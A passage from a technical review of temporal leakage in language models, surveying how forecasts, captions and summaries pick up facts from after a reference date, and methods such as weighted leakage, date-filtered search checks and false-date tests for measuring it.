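Here n is the number of claims, and v(S) is how far the prediction moves from its baseline when the model is given only the claims in S. The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out claim i.

Suppose a model must predict, as of December 2018, whether a city's bus use will fall in 2020. It predicts a fall and gives three reasons:

| Claim | Movement when shown alone | Shapley value | Leaks? |
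|---|---|---|---|
| The government told people to stay at home in March 2020 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Most passengers are commuters | 0.2 | 0.3 | No |
| Car ownership was rising in 2018 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |

The total change from the baseline to the final prediction counts as 1. The stay-at-home order and the share of commuters together move the prediction by 0.8, which is 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects, because a stay-at-home order matters more if passengers are commuters. The Shapley calculation divides that extra 0.2 equally between the two claims. Car ownership adds 0.2 whatever other claims the model is given.

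The weighted leakage rate is the leaked share of the total weight, where ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i leaks and 0 if it doesn't:

weighted leakage = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ| = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 50 percent

A simple count would give one in three, or 33 percent. If only the claim about car ownership had leaked, the weighted rate would be 20 percent, while the simple count would still be 33 percent. The formula uses absolute values because some claims move a prediction away from the final answer. In the Musk example, four of the seven claims (57 percent) leaked, but they accounted for 46 percent of the weight.

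The number of subsets doubles with each added claim, so the pipeline tests every subset only for lists of up to eight claims (256 subsets). For longer lists, it samples up to 1,200 subsets and estimates the weights by regression.

This part of the method and the two categories about the outcome don't apply to captions or summaries, because these don't make predictions that a claim could change. A checker can still use the remaining categories and the dating steps, and report a simple count of leaked claims. Zhang and colleagues leave open-ended writing to future work.

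### How much leaked into forecasts

The main experiment used 2,769 yes-or-no questions to test Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The outcomes of 1,942 questions were known before all three models' training cutoffs, so the models could have learned them. The other 827 were controls whose outcomes came after every cutoff. The table gives the range of weighted leakage across the three models.

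| Method | Outcomes the models could have learned | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only information up to the reference date | 1.0–5.2% | 0.2–0.6% |
| The same instruction, then a check by a language model without search | 0.8–1.7% | 0.2–0.5% |
| The instruction plus date-filtered web search | 4.7–13.1% | 16.7–18.5% |
| TimeSPEC, which combines search with checking | 0.8–1.8% | 2.7–4.2% |

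When the only safeguard was an instruction to ignore events after a given date, each model leaked at least five times as much when it could have learned the outcome as it did in the control group, where it could not have. The instruction may therefore reduce leakage but does not eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small amount of leakage in the control group to invented claims that happened to carry later dates.

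Search increased the number of leaks, even though its filter was supposed to exclude later pages. In the control group, the models could not have learned the outcomes in training, so the additional leaks came from the pages they retrieved.

TimeSPEC begins with date-filtered search and a draft forecast. It splits the draft's reasons into claims, dates them, and removes those that leak information from after the cutoff date. If it removes any, the model searches again with different queries and writes new reasons, which go through the same check. The model then makes its final forecast from a prompt that contains only the question and the claims that passed. Compared with date-filtered search alone, this reduced leakage by 83 to 89 percent on the questions whose outcomes the models could have learned, and lowered measured accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

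The search step helped most when a leaked fact came only slightly after the reference date. In a forecast of the basketball player Kevin Durant's 2019 salary, the reference date was 23 June and the news of the contract came out on 30 June. The model dated the news to "late June", and a checker without search accepted the claim. TimeSPEC looked up the announcement and removed the claim.

A checker can also miss leaks when the wording is vague. In a stock forecast dated 1 December 2019, the checker without search removed explicit references to COVID-19 but kept a remark about a "vaccine development catalyst", which came from a March 2020 source. A caption that says "before the downturn" could pass the check for the same reason.

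The TimeSPEC figures are probably somewhat too low, because TimeSPEC and the final evaluation use the same prompt to classify and date claims. A leak that goes undetected during writing can therefore also go undetected in the evaluation. The model can also use knowledge from its training without stating it, even though the last prompt contains only approved claims.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. In a further test of Qwen3.5-35B with only a date instruction, weighted leakage was 12 percent for court cases, 26 percent for stock rankings from the start of the pandemic, and 59 percent for basketball salaries. In 71 percent of the salary forecasts, the most influential claim was leaked. Newspapers report basketball contracts widely, so many were probably in the model's training data.

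In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) then trained two Qwen models to avoid leaks on the same three kinds of task. During training, each model writes several answers to a question. If any answer contains a leaked claim, the reward depends only on how few leaks each answer has. Accuracy counts only when all the answers are free of leaks. Leakage fell from 2–13 percent to 0.6–3.7 percent. The method leaves the model's knowledge in place, because a fact that leaks for one reference date may be legitimate evidence for a later one.

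These rates don't apply directly to descriptions such as captions. Captions could leak later information less often than forecasts, because a forecasting question mentions a later event and can prompt the model to recall it, while a caption request doesn't. They could also leak it more often, because few people who request a caption tell the model to ignore what came later.

### Search results that contain later facts

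Date filters matter to checkers as well as forecasters, because a checker may search for early sources to find out when a claim became public. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters on about 390 forecasting questions. They set each filter to the day the question opened and collected roughly 100 pages per question. They then used a language model to check the pages for information from after that day.

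| Result | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly suggested the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

The judge's scores exactly matched human labels for 76 percent of 134 sampled pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the problem is clearly common. The problem was worse for older dates, which give pages more time to change. About 46 percent of Google's pages contained later information when the filter was set to 2021, compared with 27 percent for 2025.

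El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later facts got through:

- Site owners update old pages. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles carry new links. A 2016 article had a "related articles" box that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- Page dates can be wrong. A page that gave 2020 as its last update reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
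- An omission can be informative. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether one would start by 2024.

Any of the first three can make a checker date a claim too early. Someone who relied on the missile database's publication date would conclude that the public knew about a 2023 launch in 2017. The checker should look for the date of the event in the text, compare several sources, and if possible open a copy of the page that an archive saved before the reference date. El Lahib and colleagues recommend saved copies for the same reason but did not test how well they work.

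Even the order of search results can reflect later events. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022 ranked articles about conflict in the Middle East highly. A search for "June 18" with the same limit returned mostly neutral results about the date. Checking each article's date would not reveal the problem, because the articles may be old.

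Saved pages don't fully show what a reader could have found at the time if the search system learns from its users. In *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept a collection of documents fixed and changed only which recorded searches the system could use. Including searches from after the test date raised the share of relevant items it found by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Reconstructing what a reader could have found in 2018 therefore requires restricting the search history as well as the documents.

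*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports that some fact-checking test collections take their evidence from the same article that announces the verdict, so a model can copy the answer instead of checking the claim.

A second filter that checks the text of each page can remove most of the later information. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) cut off web searches at the day before each question's outcome, then used a small language model to check every result. The model was given the cutoff date and the page but not the question, so it could not select pages by their answers. It discarded any page that mentioned an event after the cutoff, including planned and predicted events, as well as uncertain cases.

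GPT 6.1 Sol then examined 10,000 of the results that had passed both filters and flagged 137 (1.37 percent) for reporting something that happened after the cutoff. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 results that GPT 6.1 Sol had cleared. With a sample that size, about 0.3 percent of the cleared results could still contain a leak, which would raise the total to about 1.7 percent.

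The 1.37 percent is the leak rate per result, not per forecast. In a separate comparison of four models, six to eight results per forecast passed the filters on average. If leaks occurred independently, about one forecast in ten would contain at least one.

The second filter achieved its low rate while keeping only 40 to 43 percent of the results in that comparison. Some of the discarded pages were legitimate, such as those that mentioned a future event only as a plan. The filter also removed a page from September 2025 because it misclassified the page as later than an April 2026 cutoff. A checker who uses such a filter to date claims could lose the early source that proves a fact was public.

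One of their questions shows that the official date of an outcome isn't enough, because the answer can become known earlier. The question, about the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix, listed 8 June as the outcome date, so the filters allowed pages up to 7 June. A report naming the three drivers appeared on 7 June, and the filters correctly allowed it even though it revealed the answer.

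### Asking a model to spot anachronisms

A simpler approach is to ask a language model whether a statement is chronologically possible. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) tried this with GPT-4.1, now an old model. In one test, the model judged whether US presidents could have done things such as flying in an aeroplane while in office. It judged 98 to 100 percent of the statements correctly when given them in batches of 6 and 20.

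The paper reports lower accuracy for batches of ten, at 91 to 95 percent, but those figures are probably a copying error because the rows are identical to the results for pairs of presidents in another of its tests.

The mistakes mostly involved technologies introduced close to the president's time. GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected photographs of Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore in office, and a railway journey by William Henry Harrison. It wrongly accepted a photograph of John Quincy Adams as president, although he left office in 1829 and practical photography arrived around 1839. It also accepted that George W. Bush and Barack Obama could have used generative AI while president.

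GPT-4.1 answered that Ulysses S. Grant could not have used the White House telephone. The researchers counted this as a false alarm, but it looks correct. By the paper's own dates, Grant left office in 1877 and the White House had no telephone until 1879. The answer key seems to have used the date the telephone was invented instead of the date the White House got one, which is an easy mistake to make when writing a key by hand.

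In the other test, GPT-4.1 had to decide whether two, three or four presidents had all been alive at the same time. It was less accurate with larger groups, mainly because it wrongly judged that some groups' lifetimes had not overlapped.

| Size of group | Accuracy when all the groups overlapped | Accuracy when none did |
|---|---|---|
| Two presidents | 87–91% | 94–95% |
| Three presidents | 77–80% | 91–93% |
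| Four presidents | 62–66% | 93–96% |

The wording of the question also matters. When the researchers asked whether two presidents could have exchanged letters or met, GPT-4.1 mixed up what was possible with what was likely. It first answered that Rutherford B. Hayes and Dwight D. Eisenhower could not have met, then added that their lives overlapped from 1890 to 1893. A prompt for an anachronism check should ask only about dates.

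Newer models would probably do better. In the same paper, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort picked out every president born in Ohio or Virginia in all 100 attempts, while GPT-4.1 never did. GPT-5 also ordered lists of up to 43 presidents without error. But Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman did not run the anachronism tests on GPT-5, and sorting familiar names is a different task from noticing an anachronism in an ordinary sentence.

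Giving a model the relevant dates can help a great deal. *AnachroBench* (2026) tests whether models that read images judge historical consistency correctly. On 84 difficult pairs, GPT-4o's score rose from 11 to 93 percent when the prompt included the date the object was invented or adopted. One Gemini model's score rose from 73 to 92 percent, but Llama-3.2-11B's stayed at 5 percent. The test can't show whether GPT-4o had lacked the dates or failed to use them.

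A model can list each fact in a description, the date it became public, and a source for that date. A program can then compare those dates with the reference date, which avoids errors the model might make in the comparison and leaves a record that a person can correct.

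## Testing for outside knowledge that is never stated

Splitting a text into claims and dating each one detects only outside knowledge that is stated in the text. Outside knowledge can also shape a description's emphasis, tone or judgements. Suppose two captions for the invented bus table both report that boardings rose by a tenth. One leads with the growth, while the other leads with the lower figures for November and December 2018 and treats the growth with caution. The second caption passes a claim check because every figure in it is correct, but its emphasis may reflect outside knowledge that bus use collapsed in 2020.

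Nobody can tell from the caption alone whether the model used outside knowledge, since a cautious writer in 2018 might have made the same choice. A tester can change a detail of the input that shouldn't matter, such as the date attached to the same figures, and see whether the output changes.

### The same figures with another date

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, did this with economic forecasts. They gave three open models the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They instructed the models to ignore any other information about the world from the last three years. One version of the prompt gave the true date, and the other gave the same figures but dated them February 2030, which is too late for any model's training data to include what happened next. They ran both versions 100 times for each of 80 quarters between 2005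 and 2025.

The two sets of forecasts differed significantly for all three models and all three variables, most visibly around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. They should have matched if the models had followed the instruction.

The written explanations often did not reveal the cause of the forecast. In November 2008, growth was 0.8 percent, inflation was 3.7 percent and the interest rate was 1 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the risk of recession outweighed the risk of inflation, which is a reasonable reading of those numbers, and it did not always mention any real event. When the same numbers were dated 2030, it wrote that inflation was the greater risk. Only the comparison showed that the 2008 forecast probably drew on more than the figures.

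A difference between a model's outputs under two dates doesn't by itself prove that the model used outside knowledge, because changing the date can also affect outputs arbitrarily. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) changed only the current date in the hidden instructions of nine models. Scores on maths problems differed by up to 14 percentage points between the best and worst dates of the year, and no date was consistently better. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that moving the date by a single day changed whether a model's answer was right on a median of 4.3 percent of test items. The wording of answers changed far more often than the scores, which matters when comparing captions.

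Eliseev and Seleznev therefore also compared forecasts for several future dates. These usually differed from one another much less than the forecasts for the true and false dates did. Exceptions included Qwen3's growth forecasts, some of which depended on the month. A false date should keep the original month where possible, and a test needs several neutral dates to show how much the output varies anyway.

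### Four versions of each month in HindsightBench

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) is a fuller test that separates the effect of the date from the effect of the data. Its sources are 258 monthly snapshots of US economic statistics, from January 2005 to June 2026. Each snapshot contains only figures published by that month, without later revisions. A model reads a snapshot and writes eight short market hypotheses, each with a direction. A hypothesis that predicts a fall is "bearish".

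Each model sees the snapshots in four versions:

| Version | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Full context | The data, the true date and other details that identify the period |
| Date only | The data and the true date |
| Masked | The data alone |
| False date | The data with a date moved by 66 months |

In the false-date version, a tester can put an autumn 2008 date on figures from another period. If the model then writes about a crisis that isn't in the figures, it must be using what it learned in training about that date.

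Jia chose two groups of months in advance. The 11 crisis months come from the financial crisis of 2008–2009, the start of the pandemic in 2020 and the inflation of 2022. The 36 calm months are those of 2013, 2014 and 2017. For each version, the basic measure is how much more often the model was bearish in crisis months:

crisis gap = bearish share in crisis months − bearish share in calm months

A crisis gap can be legitimate, because economic data look worse in a crisis. The masked version estimates how large the gap is when the model has only the data. The date-trigger effect is what the date adds:

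date-trigger effect = crisis gap with date only − crisis gap when masked

For the false-date effect, Jia takes one set of outputs, those from the false-date version, and sorts them into crisis and calm months twice:

false-date effect = crisis gap sorted by false date − crisis gap sorted by true date

Suppose that when a model is given the date, 70 percent of its hypotheses for crisis months are bearish, compared with 30 percent for calm months, a gap of 40 points. With masked data, the shares are 45 and 30 percent, a gap of 15 points. The date-trigger effect is the difference between these gaps, 25 points. Suppose also that in the false-date version, 60 percent of hypotheses labelled with a crisis month are bearish, compared with 30 percent of those labelled with a calm month, a gap of 30 points. When the same hypotheses are grouped by the months the data really came from, the shares are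 35 and 30 percent, a gap of 5 points. The false-date effect is therefore also 25 points, so the bearish hypotheses depended mostly on the label.

### Results for 15 models

Both effects appeared in all six models from 2026 and in four of the five from 2025. The date trigger appeared in none of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure it. The table shows a selection, and its last column gives how often the model worked out the year of a masked snapshot dated before its training cutoff.

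| Model | Generation | Date-trigger effect (points) | False-date effect (points) | Year recovered from masked data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | 32.6 | 45.0 | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 21.5 | 16.1 | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | 19.3 | 18.1 | 9% |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 2025 | 41.6 | 30.9 | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 38.3 | 49.5 | 20% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 6.3, not significant | 1.6, not significant | 18% |
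| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | −4.7, not significant | 0.8, not significant | 18% |

For the most affected models, 86 to 100 percent of the false-date texts mentioned the false year, and up to 77 percent referred to a recognisable event. A claim check could catch those events but not the year, because the prompt supplied it. The check also couldn't show why a hypothesis predicted a fall.

The last column shows a limit of masking. GPT-5.5 could identify the year of every masked snapshot from before its cutoff, so removing the date did not remove its access to information about later events. If it also used that information in the masked version, the date-trigger effect understates its knowledge of them. The effect also doesn't depend on recognising the period, since Qwen3.6-27B rarely identified the year but responded strongly when the prompt gave the date.

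Model size isn't the explanation either. Qwen3-30B-A3B and its successor Qwen3.6-35B-A3B both use about 3 billion parameters at a time, but the trigger was absent in the older model and 23.7 points in the newer one. Jia couldn't identify what had changed. Among the 12 models with a measurable knowledge cutoff, the trigger appeared only in those with cutoffs after April 2024, and in all of them, so the training text may matter as much as the training method.

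The evidence on 2024 models is limited. Two of the three measurable ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, recalled market outcomes no better than chance, so there may have been little outside knowledge to detect. The finding rests mostly on Llama 3.1 70B, which recalled the right direction in 68 percent of months but did not become more bearish when given a crisis date.

The full-context and date-only versions did not differ significantly for 13 of the 15 models. For GPT-5.4-mini, one of the two exceptions, the date widened the crisis gap by 14.4 points and the other identifying details widened it by a further 19.4. A test with only a full version and a masked version would have made the entire 33.8 points look like an effect of the date. For a caption, the other identifying details could be a dataset's title, a place name or an official's name.

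Jia repeated a smaller version of the test on US government bond yields with three models. All three showed a date trigger, and two showed a significant false-date effect. The pattern therefore isn't confined to share prices, though both tasks involve judgements about financial markets.

### The period after the cutoff and the model's settings

If memory causes the date trigger, a date after the model's training cutoff should have little effect, because the model has nothing to remember about it. Jia used such months as a placebo. They contain no agreed crisis, so the measure is the bearish share with the date minus the bearish share without it. This difference ranged from −7.3 to +6.6 points across the 13 models with a result. The date triggers in the ten affected models were 14 to 42 points, although the two measures aren't identical.

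The placebo works only if the tester knows where the model's knowledge ends. Jia gave each model a date without any data and asked up to 20 times which way the market had moved, then found the last month for which the model still tended to answer. The measured cutoffs ranged from December 2023 to October 2025, and some were up to eight months earlier than the company's published date. For five models, the cutoff fell inside the period Jia had set aside as unseen, so Jia recalculated the placebo on later months.

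A model's knowledge may also fade over several months instead of stopping at a date. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) estimates when this decline starts and ends, using 200 financial questions for each month between January 2023 and September 2026. A placebo period should start when the decline ends.

The precision at which a model's weights are stored, which operators often lower to save memory, can also change the result. Jia's main result for Qwen3.6-27B, a trigger of 19.3 points, came from an 8-bit version. A 4-bit version gave 17.2 points, but a 16-bit version gave only 5.6, with a 95 percent interval of −2.3 to 13.4. Nearly all of the change came from the masked snapshots, on which the 16-bit version was somewhat more bearish in crisis months even without a date. The false-date effect was more stable, at 15.4 points.

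Reasoning settings can stop part of the test from working. Kimi-K2.6, whose provider doesn't let users turn reasoning off, reached its 16,384-token limit on 256 of the 258 masked snapshots without naming a date. Web search must be off, because otherwise the model could look up the month instead of recalling it. Anyone running the test should record the precision, reasoning settings and tools, and rerun it when any of them changes.

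### Weather records from five centuries

A model's judgement can also be biased when the prompt contains no date. Historical climatologists read chronicles, diaries and newspapers and give each month a temperature score from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm), relative to the local norm. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, asked six models to assign this score to 702 mostly German quotations from 1500 to 2000. They defined bias as the model's score minus the experts' score.

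The models' estimates were generally too cold for quotations from before 1800 and too warm for later ones. In all six models, the bias rose by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. Four of the six appear here because Creanga and Dinu retested them after removing four-digit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini".

| Model | Bias, 1500–1599 | Bias, 1800–1849 | Bias, 1900–1949 | Bias, 1950–2000 | Rise per century | Rise with dates removed |
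|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.33 | +0.46 | +1.01 | +0.81 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.53 | +0.30 | +0.59 | +0.21 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | −0.48 | +0.35 | +0.59 | +0.11 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.68 | −0.02 | +0.20 | −0.52 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

A historian would see nothing wrong with a single score. Correlation, the usual measure of accuracy, doesn't reveal the problem either. On quotations from after 1900, Gemini's scores correlated with the experts' about as well as those of a simple method based on word counts, but its average error was nearly twice as large. Anyone comparing centuries with Gemini's scores would find warming that the experts' scores don't show. The calendar year explains only 1 to 5 percent of the variation in the bias, so other errors matter far more for a single quotation.

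Creanga and Dinu suggest that the models' answers reflect a present-day belief that the world has warmed. The models could instead be estimating roughly when each quotation was written and adjusting for information about that period, which could be a reasonable inference. Either process would produce a bias that rises with the quotation's year. They favour the first explanation because removing the dates hardly changed the trend.

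That test can't fully separate the two. Some quotations still contained years abbreviated to two digits, and reports from the 19th and 20th centuries have a recognisable statistical format. Archaic spelling also reveals a text's age and makes it harder to read, and phrases such as "severe frost" may have changed meaning over five centuries. Only the quotations from before 1900 were balanced between cold, neutral and warm months, which further complicates the comparison, although the researchers also compared months of the same kind.

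The present-day explanation also has a problem, because a model that ignored the era completely should make similar errors in every century unless the texts themselves differed. The steady rise suggests that the models could still tell older quotations from newer ones, or that some other feature of the texts changed over time. Testing the quotations with false dates would help separate these possibilities. If the same quotation received a warmer score when dated 1950 than when dated 1650, the date would have to be the cause.

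Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found traces of later knowledge in a model's recall errors. They told Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, to recall US economic growth for a quarter using only data up to that quarter. Its errors were related to how far the next quarter's growth differed from professional forecasts. The model could hardly have predicted those differences. Crane and colleagues think it more likely that the model blurred neighbouring quarters together, so that a later figure affected its answer for an earlier quarter without being stated.

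### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

Forecasting tests often use a simpler check. If a model does better on questions whose outcomes were known before its cutoff than on later ones, the tester concludes that it remembered the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can indicate leakage even when there is none.

They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, so no model could have learned an outcome in training. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, a result that would count as leakage under the usual check.

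The likely reason is that a model knows most about the world shortly before its cutoff. It can forecast an event one month later from fairly fresh knowledge, but for an event a year later much of that knowledge is out of date. This advantage is legitimate. On questions from before the cutoff, it produces the same pattern as remembered answers, and the scores show only the combined result:

measured error = honest error − reduction from leakage

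The error here is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a model's average error on older questions is 0.10. Its error without leakage could be anywhere from 0.10 to the maximum of 1, so the scores alone are consistent with leakage having lowered the error by any amount from 0 to 0.90. Adding more questions doesn't narrow that range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show whether leakage occurred either, since models with and without leakage can have the same scores.

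### A jump at the cutoff or a clean comparison model

Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to measure leakage, each of which adds information that the scores lack.

One uses a known cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should become outdated gradually, whereas a model can't remember any outcome from after its training text stops. If the error jumps upward exactly at the cutoff, leakage is the likely cause:

leakage near the cutoff = error just after it − error just before it

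The method needs an accurate cutoff and enough questions on both sides of it. It measures leakage only near the cutoff, and it can miss some even there, because the training data may contain little text about the last few weeks before the cutoff.

The other uses a comparison model that could not have learned any of the outcomes. It should lose accuracy over time in the same way as the model under test, but it needn't be equally good:

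leakage = change in the tested model's error − change in the clean model's error

Suppose the tested model's error rises from 0.12 before the cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the clean model's error on the same questions rises from 0.17 to 0.21. Subtracting the clean model's increase of 0.04, which reflects the ordinary loss of accuracy, from the tested model's increase of 0.08 gives a leakage estimate of 0.04. A poorly matched comparison model will make this estimate misleading. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B when they compared it with GPT-5, which they had selected for its similar pattern over time. The estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo instead.

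The methods were tested on deliberately planted leakage. Two copies of one model were trained further on the same 95 million tokens, except that news-style documents about forecasting questions included the outcomes for one copy and had them removed for the other. The copy trained on the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the clean copy. However, the leaked outcomes improved its score by an average of only 0.024 per question, partly because they were mostly "no" and made it worse at later questions. A jump is therefore good evidence of leakage but a poor estimate of how much to subtract from a score.

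The evidence of leakage in real models was limited. None of four leading models showed a significant jump at its own cutoff when compared with unrelated models. GPT-5.5 showed a significant jump of 0.078 when Zhang and Stadie compared it with forecasts that two related models had made before the outcomes were known. The tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, so the nonsignificant results don't rule out leakage.

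### How much a partial memory improves a score

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie describe leakage as a pull from the honest forecast towards the outcome, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Suppose a forecast made without outside knowledge gives an event a probability of 0.4, and the event happens. The squared error is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. If recall of the outcome moves the model's forecast halfway to 1, the forecast becomes 0.7 and the error falls to (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Moving halfway therefore removes 0.27 of the 0.36 that perfect recall would remove, or 75 percent.

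In general, the remaining error is (1 − w)² times the honest error, so:

share of the full gain = 1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

A weight of 0.3 already brings 51 percent. The formula also shows that leakage inflates scores mainly on surprising outcomes. If the honest forecast for the same event had been 0.9, the error would have been 0.01, and a perfect memory could remove no more than that. In the experiment with planted outcomes, the gain at the highest dose was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted an even larger gain on the hardest fifth, where the model made less use of what it had read.

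### Adapting the tests to summaries and captions

None of these experiments tested a summary or caption with a false date. The date versions from HindsightBench should transfer most easily, because they need only a source that a tester can alter. For the bus table, a tester could have a model write 100 captions for each of these versions:

| Version | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The table as it is, 2015 to 2018 | The model's usual captions |
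| The same figures, with "Year 1" to "Year 4" and no place name | What the figures alone suggest |
| The same figures, dated to several four-year periods with no sharp fall afterwards | How much captions vary with any change of date |
| Another series of bus figures, dated 2015 to 2018 | Whether the emphasis follows the date |

For captions, the bearish share has to be replaced with a measure of their content, such as the share that treat the growth as temporary or fragile. Raters should judge this without knowing which version a caption comes from, so the tester first removes dates, place names and any sentence that a claim check has already flagged. Suppose that 40 of the 100 usual captions are cautious, compared with 15 without dates and 13 to 18 with the neutral dates. The true dates would then add about 25 points, while the neutral dates would change the share by at most 3. The explanation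 would be even stronger if captions for the other series also became more cautious when it was dated 2015 to 2018.

A hundred captions of one table show only how the model treats that table. For a general result, the tester needs dozens of tables and should calculate the uncertainty from differences between tables, not between captions. Series that end after the model's measured cutoff can serve as the placebo.

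Emphasis and tone are harder to score than a direction. *BAIT* (2026) lists signs of hindsight in news text, such as "it was inevitable" or blame for missing a warning, which raters could use as a checklist. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) compares how a source and its summary differ in sentiment towards the most frequently mentioned people and organisations. Such measures can pick up habits unrelated to later events. For example, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries match the beginning of a source more closely than its middle or end. The tester should therefore compare summaries of different versions of the source with one another, as well as comparing each summary with its source.

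Knowledge about a publisher can also affect tone. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that 9 percent of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets received right-leaning summaries, and only 1 percent received left-leaning ones. Summarising the same articles with the outlet's name removed or changed would show whether the name or something in the articles caused this difference.

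Long documents need more careful editing than a table, because changing a single date leaves other passages that contradict it. *Time as Structure* (2026) describes an early version of its test in which models answered questions about legal judgments that contradicted themselves for this reason. The later version shifted a whole block of related dates by the same amount and searched for any original dates that remained. News articles also mention officeholders, prices and products that reveal their date, but removing these details takes away information that a good summary might need. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes methods that also paraphrase the surrounding text, but a paraphrase can change the emphasis, which this test has to hold constant.

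The closest published experiment on summaries changed names instead of dates. *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (Zhou and Tan, 2023) used about 244,000 news articles from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned either Donald Trump or Joe Biden, and replaced one name with another throughout. When given otherwise identical articles, the three summarisers that wrote their own sentences, all from before ChatGPT, named Trump less often than other presidents. Researchers can therefore measure emphasis by changing the input, but a difference between two names may come from anything the model associates with them, not only from later events.

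Testers who alter a source should check that the model follows the alteration. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) found that older summarisers sometimes put the original name back after the researchers had replaced it. A related problem occurs with images. In *CounterCount* (2026), 16 models counted features correctly in 91.6 percent of normal pictures but only 49.5 percent of altered ones, and most wrong answers gave the usual number. These pictures, like the altered charts in bluffbench, test whether a model overrides its source rather than whether it adds to it.

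Zhang and Stadie's methods are harder to transfer. The formula for partial memory doesn't apply, because a caption has no outcome to move towards. Looking for a jump at the cutoff would require many similar sources, each followed by a notable event, with some events just before the cutoff and some just after.

A clean comparison model, one whose training text ends before the event, is more practical. The tester has both models caption tables that precede a major event and tables that don't, then checks whether the gap in caution between the models is larger for the tables that precede it. This controls for any general difference in caution between the models. *DatedGPT* (2026) provides a precedent, though for reading text rather than writing it, with models from the same family whose training text ends in different years. When the researchers used the models to score news headlines for stock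 trading, the scores from the version trained on later text produced a higher Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk), 3.65 compared with 3.20. For an event in the last few months, the previous release of a commercial model may be clean enough. For the pandemic, a tester would need a specially trained model, since the training text of every current commercial model runs well past 2020.

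## Instructions and decoding methods that keep a model to its source

Anyone who uses a language model can write a stricter prompt or ask for a different output format. Changing how the model chooses each word is harder, because it requires access to the model's scores for possible next words. Most published tests of these methods measure whether a model follows a source that contradicts what the model learned in training, or whether it can ignore events after a given date. They therefore give only indirect evidence about whether the methods stop models from adding true but unsupported facts to captions and summaries.

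### Telling the model to use only the source

The easiest option is to add a sentence to the prompt. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, measured the effect on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The ordinary prompt told the model to answer from the passage, and the strict one told it to follow the passage even if this contradicted what the model knew. On questions whose passages had the true answer replaced with a false one, the strict prompt raised the average score from 56.9 to 60.3 out of 100. On a multiple-choice test with false passages, it raised the score from 63.6 to 64.8.

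These gains are small, but the method takes almost no effort. Similar instructions did not stop models from using outside knowledge in RAGTruth or on bluffbench's altered versions of familiar datasets.

### Prompted cutoff dates

A prompted cutoff is an instruction to the model to answer as if its training text stopped on an earlier date. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used three sets of questions to test this on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, all now old models.

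| Test set | Example | Answer that respects the cutoff | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual (675 questions) | Who is US president? Cutoff 2022 | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| Semantic (303 questions) | What does "TikTok" mean? Cutoff about 2010 | A ticking sound, not the app | 70.0% |
| Counterfactual (689 questions) | In which year do the Tokyo Olympics take place? Cutoff 2018 | 2020, as scheduled, not 2021 | 19.2% |

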